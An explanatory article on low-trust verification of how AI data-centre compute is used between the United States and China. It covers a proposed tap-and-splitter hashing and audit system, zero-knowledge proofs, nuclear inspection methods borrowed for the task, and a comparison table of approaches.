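In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) of MIRI describes a system that engineers could add to existing data centres. It is meant to avoid chips that both countries have to trust. The only parts that both sides have to trust are simple ones with no digital logic, such as a splitter that divides the light in an optical fibre. Each country does its checking on its own computers.

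Suppose that somebody sends a question to an AI model in a Chinese data centre, and the United States is the inspecting party. The system would handle the question as follows:

1. The question travels over a network link to a group of accelerators, and the answer comes back the same way. An American-made network tap receives a copy of both.
2. The tap computes hashes of successive slices of the traffic. It does not know where the question begins or what it is about.
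3. The tap sends the hashes out through a fibre with a splitter, so that China sees the same signal as the United States. A Chinese computer hashes its own copy of the traffic and checks that the results match.
4. Both countries store the hashes. China keeps the traffic and a list of what it contains.
5. Later, the Americans pick some of the hashes at random. China has to produce the matching traffic in a closed room inside the data centre.
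6. At least three computers in the room, one trusted by each country and one by a third party, check the traffic against the hashes. They run the model on the question again and decide whether the agreement allowed this use.
7. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room through another split fibre.

China could not secretly swap in a more innocent question, because its hash would not match the stored one. The United States would learn that a record had passed the check, but not what the question was.

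The tap might still send information through a hidden channel, for example by varying the timing or colour of the light. Chinese equipment would therefore convert the signal to electricity and back to light, and send it on in batches or at random times. That would give China a chance to alter the hashes, so another splitter would return a copy of the forwarded signal to the American tap for checking.

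Rerunning a large model takes fast chips that are too complex for anyone to inspect fully. Cankaya's design gives each country a small, simple computer that supervises a fast chip. The small computer sends the chip the question but not China's recorded answer, then compares that answer with the chip's output. A chip rigged to cheat can't copy an answer it never received, so it has to do the calculation.

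The random audits can be quite sparse. If 1% of the records break the rules and the Americans check 300, the chance that they catch at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

If 0.1% of the records contain violations, about 3,000 random checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. That number is practically the same whether the data centre handled a million requests or a billion. This holds only if the system records all the traffic and each check recognises a violation when there is one.

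### What can stay secret, and what needs inspection

The United States could classify the internal design of its tap, since the tap's only permitted output is a number that China can calculate for itself. A backdoor in the tap could not easily send anything out. The same applies to the American computer in the closed room. But both sides would have to know what the computers were calculating, or their outputs could not match. Cankaya also suggests that the small computers could check for both countries' signatures before accepting a program, and China would be unlikely to sign American software it had not read.

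The closed room would need far stricter protection than the rest of the building, because a foreign computer there would be handling Chinese models and users' data. A rigged American computer could leak information by producing results that disagree with the others. Cankaya counts each such fault as one bit and proposes limiting the number of faults. The limit would have to be very low, because the choice of which audit to spoil also carries information. If the Americans requested 1,024 audits and one failed, its position in the sequence could convey ten bits, so 26 faults, each in a separate batch of that size, could reveal a 256-bit key.

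The United States could not take its computer home afterwards either, because the memory might contain Chinese secrets. If the computer stayed behind, Chinese engineers could open it. The two countries might have to destroy it together to protect both the Chinese data and the American design.

China and the United States would also have a lot to inspect. The simplest kind of splitter is made of fused glass fibres, which an examiner can check under a microscope. Inspectors would also have to check samples of the one-way links and any seals, and find out who made each device. They would need to continuously monitor the cables, the perimeter, the people who entered, and any suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. The system doesn't need a trusted chip, but it does need a well-guarded building. A state that dislikes having a foreign device on its accelerators may dislike foreign sensors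 around its data centre almost as much.

Cankaya's proposal is an unproven working draft, and Cankaya invites specialists to point out its mistakes. Engineers still have to find out whether simple splitters work on the fastest links in AI data centres. Training a model would be much harder to monitor than using it to answer questions, because training moves far more data between chips. Like any device, the system would also miss undeclared data centres.

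In the comments on the online version, one critic argued that rerunning a computation exactly would require developers to freeze their entire software stack. Cankaya replied that the common systems for running finished models already give identical results under fixed conditions. The critic accepted this but still expected problems with training. Another objection was that software which judges whether a use is allowed will raise false alarms, and a cheater could hide among them. Cankaya's draft does not specify a procedure for investigating alarms. It sets a cost target of less than 10% of the monitored hardware's price, and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has yet built and measured the complete system.

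The computers in the closed room might eventually become unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. China could use one to prove that a permitted model had produced a particular answer, and no American computer would need to see the answer or the model. With one existing method, a graphics chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which allows about 108 proofs a day. Cankaya calculates that 100 such chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce enough proofs each day to show with 95% confidence that violations occurred in no more than 0.028% of requests. But the standard methods reveal the model's architecture and do not exactly reproduce the rounding errors of AI chips.

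### Bubbles and old processors

Physicists have built a version of a zero-knowledge proof that needs no electronics in the sensitive part. Philippe, Glaser and colleagues explain the idea in INMM's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the proceedings of a nuclear inspectors' workshop. They thought the UK-Norway Initiative had shown that strong information barriers were possible, but doubted that any electronic barrier would satisfy "truly skeptical" parties. Alterations made to equipment at the factory are hard to detect, and hosts rarely let inspectors re-examine equipment after a secret measurement.

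They illustrate their alternative with marbles. Alice has two cups and wants to show Bob that both hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. If each cup holds 40, she secretly puts 60 in each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup to pour into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. He would count 100 whatever the number in the cups, so he learns only that the cups match.

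Suppose instead that the cups hold 40 and 30. Alice can prepare buckets with 60 and 70, but she does not know which way round Bob will pour. Half the time he gets 110 and 90 and catches her. If they repeat the game five times, her chance of being caught at least once is

1 − (1/2)^5 ≈ 0.97

In a warhead inspection, the cups are a trusted reference warhead and the one under inspection, and the buckets are detectors filled with a gel in which neutrons create visible bubbles. The host secretly preloads each detector with bubbles, and the inspector chooses which set of detectors goes with which warhead. A neutron beam then passes through each object. Where 400 neutrons would register, the host has preloaded 600 bubbles, so the total is about 1,000 everywhere. The counts vary randomly by about √1,000 ≈ 32, or 3%, whatever the object looks like. The inspector can examine the detectors afterwards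 because they no longer contain anything secret.

In computer simulations with 367 detectors, Philippe and colleagues found that a total of 1,000 per detector could be enough to reveal a large substitution, such as lead for tungsten. Higher totals make the test more sensitive to smaller changes. In a later laboratory experiment, published in *Nature Communications* in 2016, members of the group could tell matching from non-matching arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes without seeing the hidden pattern. They did not test a real warhead. With this method, a host who preloads the wrong detectors by mistake may also reveal secrets, and the inspectors still need to know that the reference warhead is genuine.

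Alexander Glaser, one of the physicists, also worked with Moritz Kütt on making electronics easier to trust. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019) describes their instrument, built around the 6502, a 1975 processor that Apple used in its early computers. The processor's designers had no reason to expect that it would be used to inspect warheads, so they are unlikely to have hidden a function in it to subvert an inspection. It also has only a few thousand transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed and simulated the entire circuit. The prototype instrument could compare the gamma rays from a radioactive source with a stored reference and report whether they matched.

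A state could manufacture a modified copy of an old processor and put an old label on it, so apparent age doesn't prove that a processor is safe to trust. But a laboratory could examine every transistor in a sample of 6502s, which is hardly possible with an AI accelerator. The 6502 performs about a million steps a second, far too few to hash a data centre's traffic. It might be fast enough for a power meter that sits outside the AI chips and takes one reading a second. The bubble detectors have no direct use with AI chips, but Cankaya's glass splitters follow the same principle of sharing only parts that are simple enough for both sides to check.

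### Choosing between the approaches

The table compares the approaches from the point of view of a designer state that wants to keep something secret. The cost entries are rough because few of the proposals include measured figures.

| Approach | What can stay secret in the device | What the rival still has to trust | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint design | Nothing | That its engineers noticed any hidden flaw, and that nobody alters the units later | Cheap parts in the UK-Norway prototypes, but years of joint work | Two friendly states tested prototypes |
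| Host's hardware, inspector's firmware | Very little | That the other side's part does its job | No published estimate | Design concept |
| Review of an existing open design | Nothing | That the review found any hidden flaw | Probably the lowest development cost | Some components exist, but no rival has accepted a complete device |
| Two rival processors | Each processor's internal design | The comparison unit and the enclosure | Perhaps 10% of the chip's price instead of 5% | Outline only |
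| Separate computers with split fibres | Each computer's internal design | The splitters, the one-way links and the guarding of the building | Target of under 10% of the hardware's price | Working draft |
| Non-electronic detectors | Nothing, although the inspected object stays secret | That the reference object is genuine | Needs a neutron source and special detectors | Laboratory experiment on metal cubes |
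| Old processors | Nothing | That the chips are unaltered originals | Cheap parts | Laboratory prototype |

Rival processors and separate computers are the best options for a government that insists on classifying its hardware. Both need a public specification, so the government could hide how its device worked but not what it did. It might also have less reason to classify, because a rival who learns the layout of a device's tamper sensors gains much less if the device is a tap protected by guards and cross-checks than if it sits unguarded inside the rival's own servers.

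The two countries could also use different approaches for different parts. Aarne and Petrie expect that reviewers could check software and chip logic once they are designed, while the enclosure may need close collaboration from the start. The United States and China could design the enclosures and optical parts together, agree on a public specification for the calculations, and each build their own computers. They could try this on a single closed room, which Cankaya thinks might need only three server racks, before either country had to put anything new inside its AI chips.
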